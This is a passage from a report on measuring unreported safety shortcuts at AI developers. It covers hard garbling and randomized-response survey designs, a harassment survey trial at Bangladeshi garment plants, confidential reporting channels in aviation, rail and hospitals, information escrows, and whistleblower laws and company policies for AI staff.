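With a garbling rate of 20%, the system would turn about 72 of the 360 truthful "no" answers into "yes". If the other 40 people answered honestly, the file would hold 112 "yes" records, and each would have a 36% chance of coming from someone who actually answered "yes", the same as with the die. If only 20 of the 40 dared to say "yes", the chance would fall to 21%. If the engineer were the only one, the system would add about 80 false "yes" records to hers, and the chance would be just over 1%. So as fewer people dare to answer honestly, a "yes" becomes safer for the respondent with garbling but more dangerous with the die.

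Garbling also prevents a manager from enforcing an order to answer "no", because "yes" records appear even if everyone obeys. Under randomized response, any "yes" might show that someone had disobeyed.

Boudreau and colleagues put the employee's decision into a formula. Let *g* be the garbling rate and *r* the share of staff who answer "yes". The chance that a recorded "yes" is one that the person really gave is

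*r* / (*r* + *g*(1 − *r*))

An employee with something to report will answer "yes" if

*b* + (1 − *g*)(*s* − *ℓK*) ≥ 0

Here *b* is the satisfaction she gets from speaking up, *s* is the good she expects a recorded "yes" to do, *ℓ* is the probability she assigns to the record leaking, and *K* is the harm a leak would do her. *K* rises with the chance that her recorded "yes" is real, so garbling lowers it. Garbling also makes answering "no" less protective, because the system might record a "yes" anyway, and this is where the 1 − *g* comes from.

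As an invented example, suppose *b* and *s* are both 1, the engineer thinks a leak has a 50% chance of happening, and the harm to her from certain exposure is 10. If asked directly, she gets 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 and says "no". With a garbling rate of 20% and a tenth of staff answering "yes", the harm from a leak falls to about 3.6, the sum rises to about 0.4, and she says "yes". With a garbling rate of 1%, her recorded "yes" would have a 92% chance of being real, so she would say "no".

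In this model, any action the company takes because of a report is a "leak", even if no hacker or careless auditor exposes the report. If a report leads the company to send a team lead on a course, for example, he learns something about what his staff said.

### What students did in the laboratory

Chassang and Zehnder tested their predictions at the University of Lausanne in 2015. According to *Data and Code for: Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024), they ran 36 sessions of about 90 minutes with a total of 720 students, who earned 37 Swiss francs on average.

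In the first wave of sessions, hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions, as predicted. But randomized response did much better than predicted. Some participants also made false accusations, which caused a small but persistent bias in the estimates of how much each design helped. Chassang and Zehnder could account for both results with a standard model of players who do not reason perfectly.

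In the second wave, participants could learn from what had happened to other people. Their behaviour converged on the theoretical prediction, and Chassang and Zehnder conclude that organisations cannot rely on randomized response as a regular tool. The experiment does not show how long this would take in a real company, where more than 37 francs is at stake and people answer a survey once or twice a year. Staff at an AI developer might converge quickly, since many of them could work out the argument themselves and explain it to their colleagues. A first survey with dice might still go reasonably well, but I would be more worried about the fourth or fifth.

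### Subtracting the garbled answers

The estimate of the true share is

π̂ = (recorded share of "yes" − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

In the example, 112 of the 400 records (28%) are "yes". Subtracting 20% and dividing by 0.8 gives 10%. As with any of these methods, the formula recovers the share of people who *answered* "yes", so anyone who still lies to the system lowers the estimate.

The simplest way to garble is to give each "no" its own 20% chance of becoming a "yes". The standard error is then about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the die and 1.5 for a direct question that everyone answers truthfully. Most of the error comes from not knowing how many answers the system changed. It changes 72 on average, but seven or eight more or fewer in a typical survey.

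The system can avoid most of this by picking exactly 80 of the 400 records at random, before anyone answers, and setting them to "yes". The auditor is then uncertain only about how many of the 80 belong to people who said "yes" anyway. That number averages eight and typically varies by only two or three. The standard error falls to about 1.7 points, close to that of the truthful direct question. Randomized response cannot do this, because nobody can fix how many of 400 private die rolls will land on 1.

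Boudreau and colleagues call this *blocked* garbling, and it is most useful when few people have something to report. Garbling team by team makes team-level estimates more precise but protects people less. Suppose the system sets exactly one record to "yes" in a team of five. If the file leaks and shows two "yes" records, the team lead knows that at least one of those two people really said "yes". Boudreau and colleagues suggest garbling each answer independently where leaks or retaliation are an especially serious concern, as they may well be at an AI developer.

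### Two garment plants in Bangladesh

The first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory took place at a clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers, where retaliation was a realistic fear. The company wanted to know how its managers treated workers. Boudreau and colleagues arranged phone interviews at two of its plants, which ran from September to November 2021 according to the trial's registration, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*. An institute at BRAC University in Dhaka called workers outside working hours, at a time when they could talk privately.

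The interviewers tried to recruit 3,578 workers and surveyed 2,245, or 63%. They could not reach most of the rest, probably because the company had old phone numbers. Of those they reached, 96% agreed to take part. About four-fifths of the respondents were women, while more than 90% of managers were men.

Interviewers asked whether, in the past year, the worker's supervisor had threatened them, physically harassed them or sexually harassed them. For each question they read out a list of examples, and the worker said "yes" if any had happened, without saying which. The researchers randomly varied three things:

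- **Garbling.** About half the workers answered directly. For the others, the system set two in every ten records to "yes". Interviewers explained that a "yes" would always stay a "yes", and that at least one in five responses would go down as "yes" whatever people said.
- **Rapport.** Some interviewers first chatted with the worker about family and hobbies, following a planned outline.
- **Team identifiers.** Some workers did not have to name their production line or supervisor.

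In the control group, which had direct questions, no extra rapport and team identifiers, 9.9% reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Garbling raised these rates by 4.5, 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points. Boudreau and colleagues express the increases as 45%, 290% and 271%, but the two largest percentages start from a very small base. In a control group of about 400, a rate of 1.5% is six people. Pooling all the groups gives a steadier comparison:

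| Reported in the past year | Direct question | Hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The other two changes had much smaller effects. Removing team identifiers may have raised reports of physical harassment by about three points, but the evidence was borderline, and the change had no detectable effect on answers to the other two questions. Rapport had no significant effect overall. It may have encouraged women to report sexual harassment and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Rapport and removing identifiers may have helped more in combination with garbling, though the test was significant only for threats. That pattern would make sense if people have to trust the system before it can reassure them.

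Garbling also raised men's reports of threats by 12 points and women's by less than three. The researchers had not predicted this difference and could not explain it.

Because many workers had named their teams, Boudreau and colleagues could extend the estimator to 112 production teams. They estimated that at least one worker reported threats in 72% of teams, sexual harassment in 40%, and physical harassment in 25%. The problem was therefore too widespread to solve by firing a few bad supervisors.

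The study also describes victims as isolated. Among teams with one person reporting sexual harassment, only 8% had a second. The figures were 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. Requiring two complaints before investigating would miss most of these cases. But the estimates rest on about seven garbled interviews per team, and the average team had 53 members. If 7.7% of a whole team that size would report sexual harassment, that is about four people, so a victim may not be the only one on the team, even if victims are isolated from one another.

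### Did garbling make people more honest?

Nobody knows what the supervisors actually did, so the experiment has to assume that higher reported rates are more accurate, the same "more is better" assumption that misled researchers about the crosswise model. Hard garbling is less vulnerable to this problem because the respondent answers an ordinary yes-or-no question and the system randomly records some answers as "yes". Still, a confused worker could say "yes" because she had just heard that some "yes" answers were needed.

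Boudreau and colleagues asked two comprehension questions, and 8.8% of workers in the garbling group got at least one wrong. These workers reported slightly more harassment than the others. When the researchers counted all of these workers' answers as "no", the effects of garbling shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained clear. This is a harsh test, since some of these workers had presumably been harassed.

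The wording is a more serious problem. Workers in the garbling group heard that "our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue", and the others did not hear it at that point in the interview. This assurance, rather than the garbling, may explain the whole difference between the groups. However, all workers had already received a strong promise of confidentiality. The researchers also asked all workers directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. If the script had simply made workers trust the survey, those who had just gone through the garbled questions should have been more likely to say "yes", but they were no more likely to do so. Boudreau and colleagues admit that they cannot settle the matter.

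Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues have since planned a larger trial that might show whether workers respond to the actual level of protection. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (2025) describes a design for 5,377 workers at three to five factories, all given similar reassurances. A third of the workers would answer directly, a third with a garbling rate of 20% and a third with a rate of 1%. If workers respond to the actual protection, the 20% rate should produce more reports than the 1% rate. If both rates produce the same number of reports, workers may value any deniability at all, or they may not be thinking about probabilities.

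The trial also includes a question about whether an accident has killed anyone at the factory. Newspapers cover such accidents, so the researchers can check whether garbling produces false reports. Interviews were due to finish in early 2026. The trial's registry entry (Boudreau, 2026), last updated in January 2026, has no results, but the plan mentions two smaller follow-ups, a community survey and a pilot, in which garbling again raised reports of all three kinds of harassment.

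### Who runs the system, and what can they do with a "yes"?

As with software dice, the employee has to trust whoever runs the system, because the operator could record her real answer, or change no answers, without her knowing. In Bangladesh, the interviewers heard every real answer and entered it as a code that hid the answer from the researchers. One interviewer did not follow the procedure, so the researchers discarded that person's 101 interviews.

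Boudreau and colleagues think this trust is easier to build when an outside organisation surveys the same workers repeatedly. They accept that randomized response, despite its problems, may be the better choice for a single survey by a stranger. People may follow a die's instructions the first time, but they may need several rounds before they trust a garbling system.

*Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* proposes a version of randomized response that stops respondents from cheating. Moran and Naor's envelopes had the same purpose. An AI developer's staff is one of the few workforces that could check the cryptography.

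The other drawback is that a recorded "yes" proves very little. In the example, 72 of the 112 people recorded as "yes" saw nothing. An executive who questioned all 112 would mostly be talking to people with nothing to report, and would lead other employees to distrust the next survey. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers, suggests that a company could respond to garbled reports with training or a more thorough annual review. Firing a manager would need a separate investigation. At an AI developer, a similarly mild response might be to recheck a team's evaluation records, which does no harm if the survey system generated the "yes".

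Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel had earlier modelled this problem, with managers who can threaten retaliation and some employees who lie to hurt a manager. As Boudreau and colleagues explain it, the advice is to start with weak consequences and make reports vague enough that people are willing to complain, and only then to strengthen the consequences while keeping the reports equally vague. The garment experiment completed the first step, but as far as the published studies show, nobody has yet tried the second in a real workplace with garbled reports.

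Even an inspection can expose the person whose report prompted it. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an auditor who receives reports in confidence and then decides which organisation or team to inspect. If an inspection soon follows the engineer's report, and only three people knew about the shortened tests, her team lead can narrow the source to those three without seeing the report. Richter and Kusner name AI developers as a case where this matters, because staff are likely to notice many risks before any outsider does.

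If the auditor chooses some inspections at random, an inspection no longer proves that someone complained. Richter and Kusner show that the simplest way of doing this is nearly useless. Suppose there are ten teams, and the auditor wants to guarantee that anyone trying to infer a particular report from the inspections would detect it at most ten percentage points more often than they would raise a false alarm. If she sometimes picks a team at random and otherwise picks the one with the most reports, she can choose the most-reported team at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by pure chance. Richter and Kusner do better by adding noise to a running count of each team's reports and inspecting the team with the highest noisy count. That works well only when one team has clearly more reports than the others, so a lone report about a serious shortcut would still tend not to lead to an inspection.

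### Employees who want to protect the company, or slow it down

Everything so far assumes that the employee fears for herself. An engineer with shares in an AI developer might instead worry that a published finding that a tenth of staff kept quiet about shortened evaluations could delay a release or lower the company's value. Hard garbling hides her answer, but it cannot hide the company's overall result, because the survey is meant to measure it.

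In the decision formula, *s* is then negative. Even if nobody could trace her answer (*K* = 0), she would say "no" whenever the harm she expected from a recorded "yes" clearly outweighed the satisfaction of speaking up. Raising the garbling rate would not help if she understood the estimator. At a rate of 20%, switching her answer from "no" to "yes" adds an average of 0.8 to the number of "yes" records, but the auditor then divides by 0.8, so the switch moves the final estimate by the same average amount as in a direct survey.

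The same arithmetic applies to people who exaggerate, such as an employee who wants development slowed and reports a shortcut she never saw. Twenty such people among the 400 would add five percentage points to the estimate, the same as with a direct question. Garbling might even encourage them, since it makes a false "yes" as deniable as a true one.

We can mostly only guess how strong these motives are. Money alone seems a fairly weak reason to lie. One answer among 400 changes the estimate by a quarter of a percentage point, which will hardly affect the value of anyone's shares, whereas retaliation would fall entirely on the engineer. But people also lie out of loyalty or conviction without calculating what they gain, and colleagues who talk to one another can shift the estimate together. The research on shared rewards mentioned earlier also suggests that the motive to lie may be stronger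 than this calculation implies, since groups became more dishonest when their members stood to gain together.

The garbling studies offer only indirect evidence. In Lausanne, some students made false accusations by answering "yes", though the resulting bias was small. In Bangladesh, Boudreau and colleagues checked whether ambitious workers were using the survey to get their supervisors removed. Factories there usually want supervisors to have at least eight years of schooling, so workers with that much schooling had more to gain from a vacancy. Garbling did not consistently raise their reports more than other workers'. This is mildly reassuring about career motives, but it has little bearing on a workforce that owns part of the company, or one that disagrees about whether the company should be building its product.

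An auditor could similarly compare an AI developer's employees who have a lot of equity with contractors who have none. A lower rate among the employees could mean that they were protecting the company, but it could equally mean that the contractors do different work and see different things.

The auditor could look for exaggeration more directly by asking about an event that never happened, as researchers did to test the crosswise model. Catching protective "no" answers is harder because she would need an event that staff certainly saw, and if it is already public, even a loyal employee has no reason to deny it.

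## How much do anonymous reporting channels catch?

Where researchers had an independent count to compare with, reporting systems had caught anywhere from 1% to a little over half of what happened. Researchers choose whom to survey, but a reporting channel, such as a hotline or a web form, relies on people to come forward. The number of reports therefore depends on both how often things go wrong and how willing people are to speak.

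### Why a rising count can be good news

Suppose 40 employees of an AI developer know of a skipped safety step, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it through the company's channel. The channel receives about two reports that year. The company then improves its testing and its channel, so that the next year only 20 employees know of a skipped step, but 40% of them report it. The channel now receives eight reports, four times as many as before, even though half as many people have something to report.

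People can also decline to answer a survey, but the auditor knows how many she asked and how many refused. If 1,992 of 2,000 employees never use a channel, they may have seen nothing, be afraid to report, or not know the channel exists.

AIWI's *AI Companies*, a set of ratings of developers' whistleblowing systems, warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily a good sign. It cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Listening to staff may have prevented trouble, or well-run companies may attract more reports and break fewer rules.

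### How pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to slides by NASA (2021).

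The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA had promised reporters some protection, but it was also the agency that could suspend their licences, and the pilots' union wanted somebody else to receive the reports. In 1976 the job went to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works like this, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

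1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends in a report, with their name and address on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, without identifying the reporter.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to ask for details.
4. NASA sends the strip back to the reporter as proof of submission, removes anything that could identify them, and destroys the original.
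5. Some of the stripped reports go into a public database. FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share at less than 20%.

A report is therefore confidential while NASA holds the strip and anonymous afterwards. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's identity.

The returned strip also helps protect the reporter from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violations in the previous five years and have reported within ten days. About 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, according to AOPA, so immunity is not the only reason people report.

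An AI developer that copied these terms would protect an engineer who ran the wrong test by mistake, but not a team lead who deliberately stopped the tests after eight days. That may be fair, but it gives the team lead no reason to report himself, and many of the important shortcuts at AI developers are probably deliberate.

### What the pilots' reports cannot show

The number of reports ASRS receives does not directly measure how dangerous flying is. Reports rose about 22-fold, from about 400 a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but the danger of flying did not rise by that much. Reports also fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

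The number of reports also depends on how they reach the channel. NASA expects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, including about 107,000 that airlines forward from their own reporting programmes (*Supporting Statement*, 2025). If another large airline began forwarding its reports, the total would jump even if safety hadn't changed.

The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to determine trends or how common different problems are. Some people have never heard of the system, and others do not think an incident is serious enough to report. Nobody investigates most reports, so their accuracy is uncertain too. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from flight recorder data. NASA eventually surveyed pilots instead to try to measure how often incidents happen.

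The reports are much better for finding hazards, because one clear report may be enough to get a problem fixed. After an ASRS alert in 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather. NASA had sent more than 7,400 alerts by the end of that year. An AI developer could likewise act on what each report to its channel describes, without treating the number of reports as a measure of safety.

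### Close calls on the railways

American railways have a similar scheme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). Employees send reports to NASA, which removes their names and passes the reports to a team of union members, managers and federal inspectors. The team looks for causes and recommends changes.

Ranney, Davey and colleagues' *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (2019) studied the scheme at four pilot sites. Derailments fell by 20–41% at three of them, but not all of these drops were statistically significant. The evaluators chose measures to suit each site, and one drop occurred only in periods when employees used the system heavily. Choices like these make it easier to find an improvement by chance.

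Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, that participating railways had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently over time. They could not rule out other explanations, such as safety measures unrelated to the reporting system, so it remains uncertain how many accidents the system prevents.

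The number of reports fell by 64% from 2019 to 2020, as the pandemic cut train services and many employees who knew the system left. By May 2024 it had still not returned to its 2018 peak, although more railways had joined.

Confidentiality also made the reports less useful. Some employees left out details that might identify them, and NASA's analysts removed more. When NASA phoned for further information, it reached only 50–60% of the people who had filed reports. These problems may be worse at small railways, where it is easier to guess who wrote a report, and a safety team at an AI developer is even smaller.

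NASA also holds each report for at least 30 days so that the railway cannot easily connect it with a recent event, and processing can take up to 90 days. If an AI developer's channel had the same rule, a report about tests that stopped three weeks before a launch would arrive after the launch. NASA has since added a warning for urgent hazards that takes up to five days.

Companies choose whether to join C3RS, just as employees choose whether to report. Only 23 of nearly 800 railways were taking part when the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it. The railways that stayed out employed about 77% of the eligible workers. Some of those railways said they already had similar systems, and some had concerns about confidentiality. FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting* describes how the largest freight railways later promised to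 join. By August 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed one of them, Norfolk Southern, with a pilot programme. A voluntary channel for the whole AI industry could have the same gap, and its statistics would then cover only the developers that joined.

### Checking staff reports against hospital records

To measure how much a channel misses, researchers need to find the events another way and then check how many of them people reported. Hospitals are a good place to do this because patients' records often show that something went wrong even if nobody reported it.

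The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals for their incident reports on harm that its reviewers had already found among a national sample of older and disabled patients who left hospital in October 2008. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) reports that the hospitals' systems had captured only 14% of these events. Staff had reported none of the "never events", errors so serious that they should never happen, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet (2012), a government site on patient safety.

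Fear may explain only a small part of the underreporting. Hospital administrators said that 61% of all the events went unreported because staff did not see them as reportable, and that another 25% were events staff would normally report but did not. If the administrators were right, a more private form would have done little about the 61%. But they were describing other people's motives, and misunderstanding is a more comfortable explanation for a hospital than fear.

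The inspector general recommended giving hospitals a list of events that staff could report. An AI developer could give its staff a similar list, with entries such as "an evaluation ended before its planned date", so that they don't have to decide what counts as an "incident".

A second study, in 2011, found that voluntary staff reports caught an even smaller share of incidents. David Classen and colleagues examined 795 patient records at three American hospitals and compared several ways of finding harm. Together, the methods found 393 harmful events. Reviewers who searched the records for warning signs found 354 of these, while voluntary staff reports caught four, or 1%.

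The share of patient harm events that hospitals missed fell from 86% in an earlier study to 49% in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events, Limiting Information* (2025), but the two studies cannot show whether staff became more willing to report. TechTarget presented the drop as a great improvement, but the newer study counted an event as captured if *any* of a hospital's surveillance systems found it, not only staff reports. Record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

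Hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events with enough information. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals also passed few captured events on to regulators.

### Unreported injuries at work

Employers' injury records have similar gaps. In 2006, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared the official national survey of workplace injuries and illnesses, which relies on employers' records, with other sources in Michigan and reported that the survey had missed 61% of the cases. Using the overlap between sources to estimate how many cases were in none of them, they put the share missed at as much as 68%.

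Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) studied contractors on a large American construction site and found that companies with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their official reports, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. If a company of each kind had 100 eligible injuries, the one with the poor climate would report 19 and the other 53, so a ranking by reported injuries would make the company with the poor climate look safer.

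| Events | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Harm at three hospitals (Classen and colleagues) | 1% |
| Harm to hospital patients, 2008 (HHS OIG) | 14% |
| Construction injuries, poor safety climate (Probst and colleagues) | 19% |
| Work injuries and illnesses in Michigan (Rosenman and colleagues) | 32–39% |
| Construction injuries, good safety climate (Probst and colleagues) | 53% |
| Nursing-home falls with major injury and a hospital stay (HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*) | 57% |

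The first two rows come from staff reports, while the rest depend mainly on what employers or nursing homes passed on. None of the studies compared anonymous with named reporting, so they cannot show how much anonymity would help.

An AI developer needs to measure its own capture rate to estimate total events from its reports, because these rates vary too widely for it to borrow one. Ten reports would mean about 1,000 events at a capture rate of 1%, but only about 19 at 53%.

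### Reports that wait for a second witness

An *information escrow* is a reporting channel for people who do not want to be the first to speak up. They leave a sealed report with a third party, who releases it only if someone else names the same person or event. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed the idea in 2012, with sexual harassment as one of the main uses, and the American nonprofit Callisto has since built a matching system for survivors of sexual assault.

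The engineer might use an escrow even if she would never send an ordinary report, because her team lead learns nothing unless a colleague also comes forward. Two accounts are harder to dismiss than one, and they make it less obvious whom to punish.

But requiring a match can keep many reports from being released. Suppose three people know that the tests stopped early, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting. An ordinary channel has a 49% chance of receiving at least one report, while an escrow has only a 10% chance of receiving the two it needs. To do as well as the ordinary channel, the escrow would have to raise each person's chance of reporting from 20% to about 49%. With ten witnesses the gap is smaller, at 62% for the escrow and 89% for the ordinary channel.

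An escrow that releases reports only when they match will never release a lone witness's report, however serious the matter. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that an escrow that matched reports within teams would have kept most reports of sexual harassment at the Bangladeshi garment plants sealed. Some of the worst shortcuts at an AI developer may also have only one witness, because a shortcut is easier to hide when fewer people know about it.

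Matching is also harder for safety concerns than for harassment, where two reporters can name the same person. One colleague might report "the bioweapons tests" and another "the launch file", and if both meant the same evaluation, the escrow would have to match them. Asking reporters to name the model and the evaluation would help. A developer could also let reporters choose a date, preferably before the model's launch, when the escrow would release their report even without a match. This would protect reporters less, but a report that stayed sealed until after the launch would be of little use.

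### The channels open to AI staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on its investigation. At least quarterly, it must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing.

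SB 53 covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of the law, as well as a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that a bill California's governor vetoed in 2024 defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for protected information.

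SB 53 would probably cover the engineer who runs safety evaluations, but perhaps not a colleague in sales who overheard the same story. The engineer's concern might not amount to a catastrophic danger, but she would have a stronger case if the company's published safety framework had promised the missing tests, because the law requires developers to follow their frameworks.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, launched a secure whistleblowing tool in November 2025 that lets AI developers' staff report to it directly. The EU's general whistleblowing directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so staff would have a weaker basis for reporting a safety shortcut that broke no rule.

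No equivalent federal law existed in the United States at the end of 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley and six colleagues from both parties had introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May that year, but new federal protections were unlikely in the short term, according to Transformer. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill would protect staff who told the government or their employer about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody had broken a law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights. It would not protect staff who went to the press, and probably not those who reported highly speculative fears.

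Companies' own policies vary too. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, published their answers to a questionnaire about whistleblowing:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy public? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anonymous reports? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, no technical measures specified |
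| Explicitly covers pressure to lower safety standards? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

These are the companies' own descriptions. Google DeepMind's "yes" refers to a public code of conduct backed by several internal policies, and AIWI does not count the company's whistleblowing policy as public. Anthropic was about to publish its policy when Transformer wrote about it in December 2025. OpenAI and xAI told the Institute that their policies set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. Transformer criticised OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute.

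Some staff don't know about these channels or don't trust them. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that a large share did not know or understand their company's system. One former insider said that managers would automatically learn if an employee had taken whistleblowing training. A respondent to AIWI's survey expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

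None of the six companies that AIWI rated (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) published how many reports it received or what happened to them, but slightly more than half of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study did. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information each year about the reports from AI staff that the office has reviewed. This won't cover concerns that employees raised only inside their companies, and most people seem to raise concerns internally first. Three-quarters of award recipients in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to do so, according to the commission's 2021 report, which AIWI cites.

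Even complete figures would not show what the channels had missed. To find out, an auditor could copy the hospital studies by drawing a random sample of safety evaluations, using computer logs to identify those that ended early, and checking how many of those were reported.

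## What have surveys found about hidden shortcuts in other industries?

Surveys of pilots, accountants, scientists and athletes have usually found more trouble than official records show. Researchers could not check individual answers in any of these surveys, so nobody knows how much of the gap is real. In several cases, institutions that stood to look bad withheld the results or refused to help collect them.

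### Asking 25,000 pilots what went wrong

NASA designed a telephone survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, because voluntary reports could not show how often things went wrong in the air. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) traces the idea to a White House commission on aviation safety. NASA's contractor, Battelle, completed 25,720 interviews with airline pilots before the survey ended in December 2004, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009). The trade publication AIN put the project's cost at $11.3 million in *NASA Set To Release Pilot Safety Survey* (2007).

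Interviewers asked pilots how many hours and flights they had flown in a recent period, and how many times events such as a bird strike, a fire or a total engine failure had happened on those flights. Dividing the events by the hours gives a rate. If 1,000 pilots flew 100 hours each and reported 50 bird strikes, the rate would be 50 per 100,000 hours.

These were direct questions, with no dice or lists. The designers feared that pilots would underreport if a question seemed to blame them, so a typical question asked how often "an aircraft on which you were a crewmember" had experienced a particular event. A survey at an AI developer could similarly ask whether an evaluation the respondent worked on had ended before its planned date, without asking who ended it.

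NASA's team spent years designing its survey and chose telephone interviews after a trial with 600 pilots. The interviews cost $85 each and had a response rate of 81%. Postal questionnaires cost $67 each and had a response rate of 70%, and pilots left 4.8% of the questions on them blank.

The harder decision was how far back to ask pilots to remember. Five pilots tried to list every takeoff and landing of the past four weeks from memory, then again from their logbooks. After comparing the lists, the survey's methodologist recommended asking about one week only. But serious events are so rare that one week would have included very few, and many pilots in the trial complained that short periods left out things they wanted to report. After testing periods from one week to six months, the team settled on 60 days. Apart from the logbook exercise, nobody checked how accurate the answers were for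 any of these periods.

About 80% of the pilots thought to be eligible completed the interview, though GAO puts the response rate at 64–67% when it counts pilots the interviewers never found. When Anthropic messaged staff about Claude, a much less sensitive subject, only 31% answered.

### What the pilots' privacy cost

Interviewers did not ask for the date of an event or the aircraft involved. Battelle stored names and answers in separate systems and recorded only the week of each interview. The team tried interviewing the same pilots repeatedly, but it could link a pilot's interviews only if the pilot remembered a code word, and it soon gave up.

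These precautions protected pilots well but made their answers harder to use. The National Research Council concluded that rates by aircraft type were very difficult to analyse because nobody could connect an event to a type of aircraft. It was also hard to tell how many separate events the pilots were describing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA* points out that a pilot and co-pilot might both report the same bird strike.

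One remedy is to divide each report by the number of people who could have made it, so that each report of a bird strike on an aircraft with a crew of three counts as a third of a strike. But some pilots had flown several types of aircraft with different crew sizes in the 60 days, and the survey did not ask which type the bird had hit.

The same correction could turn a staff survey at an AI developer into a rough count of incidents. Suppose a fifth of the staff take part, and ten of them know of a shortened evaluation. Scaled up to the whole staff, that is 50 people. If each of the ten also says that five people knew about the evaluation, including themselves, each answer counts as a fifth, and the estimate is ten shortened evaluations. But the extra question makes respondents easier to identify, especially someone who answers "only me". It also relies on people knowing how many others know,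 which is difficult when everybody is keeping quiet.

### Were the pilots' numbers too high?

Battelle used flight statistics to estimate national totals from some of the pilots' answers, and these totals did not match the FAA's figures. FAA officials objected that the survey relied on pilots' perceptions and could not measure true rates, though they accepted that it might show trends. The NASA researchers leading the project said they had never meant the survey to produce national totals.

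At least one mismatch had an innocent explanation, because the survey asked about all bird strikes while the FAA required pilots to report only those that caused significant damage. Researchers have estimated that up to 80% of bird strikes never reach the FAA's database. If 80% are missing, an accurate survey would find five times as many bird strikes as the database holds, so the discrepancy would be a reason to trust the survey.

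Some evidence also suggests that the answers followed real changes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, pilots had good reason to stay behind a closed cockpit door. Their reports of leaving the cockpit to deal with disruptive passengers fell from about 800 to about 300 per 100,000 hours, while reported bird strikes hardly changed. This supports using the answers to track trends, but the comparison would not reveal an error that stayed constant over time.

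The National Research Council found more serious problems when it examined the data. A substantial fraction of the pilots who reported any events gave implausibly large numbers, and many rounded their answers. A few such errors can badly distort a rate. In the example with 50 bird strikes, an interviewer who typed 30 instead of 3 for a single pilot would raise the rate from 50 to 77. The interviewing software could have flagged unlikely numbers, but NASA's team used few such checks, partly because it did not want to second-guess pilots. A yes-or-no question limits the effect of errors, since one wrong answer among 1,000 changes the result by only a tenth of a percentage point.

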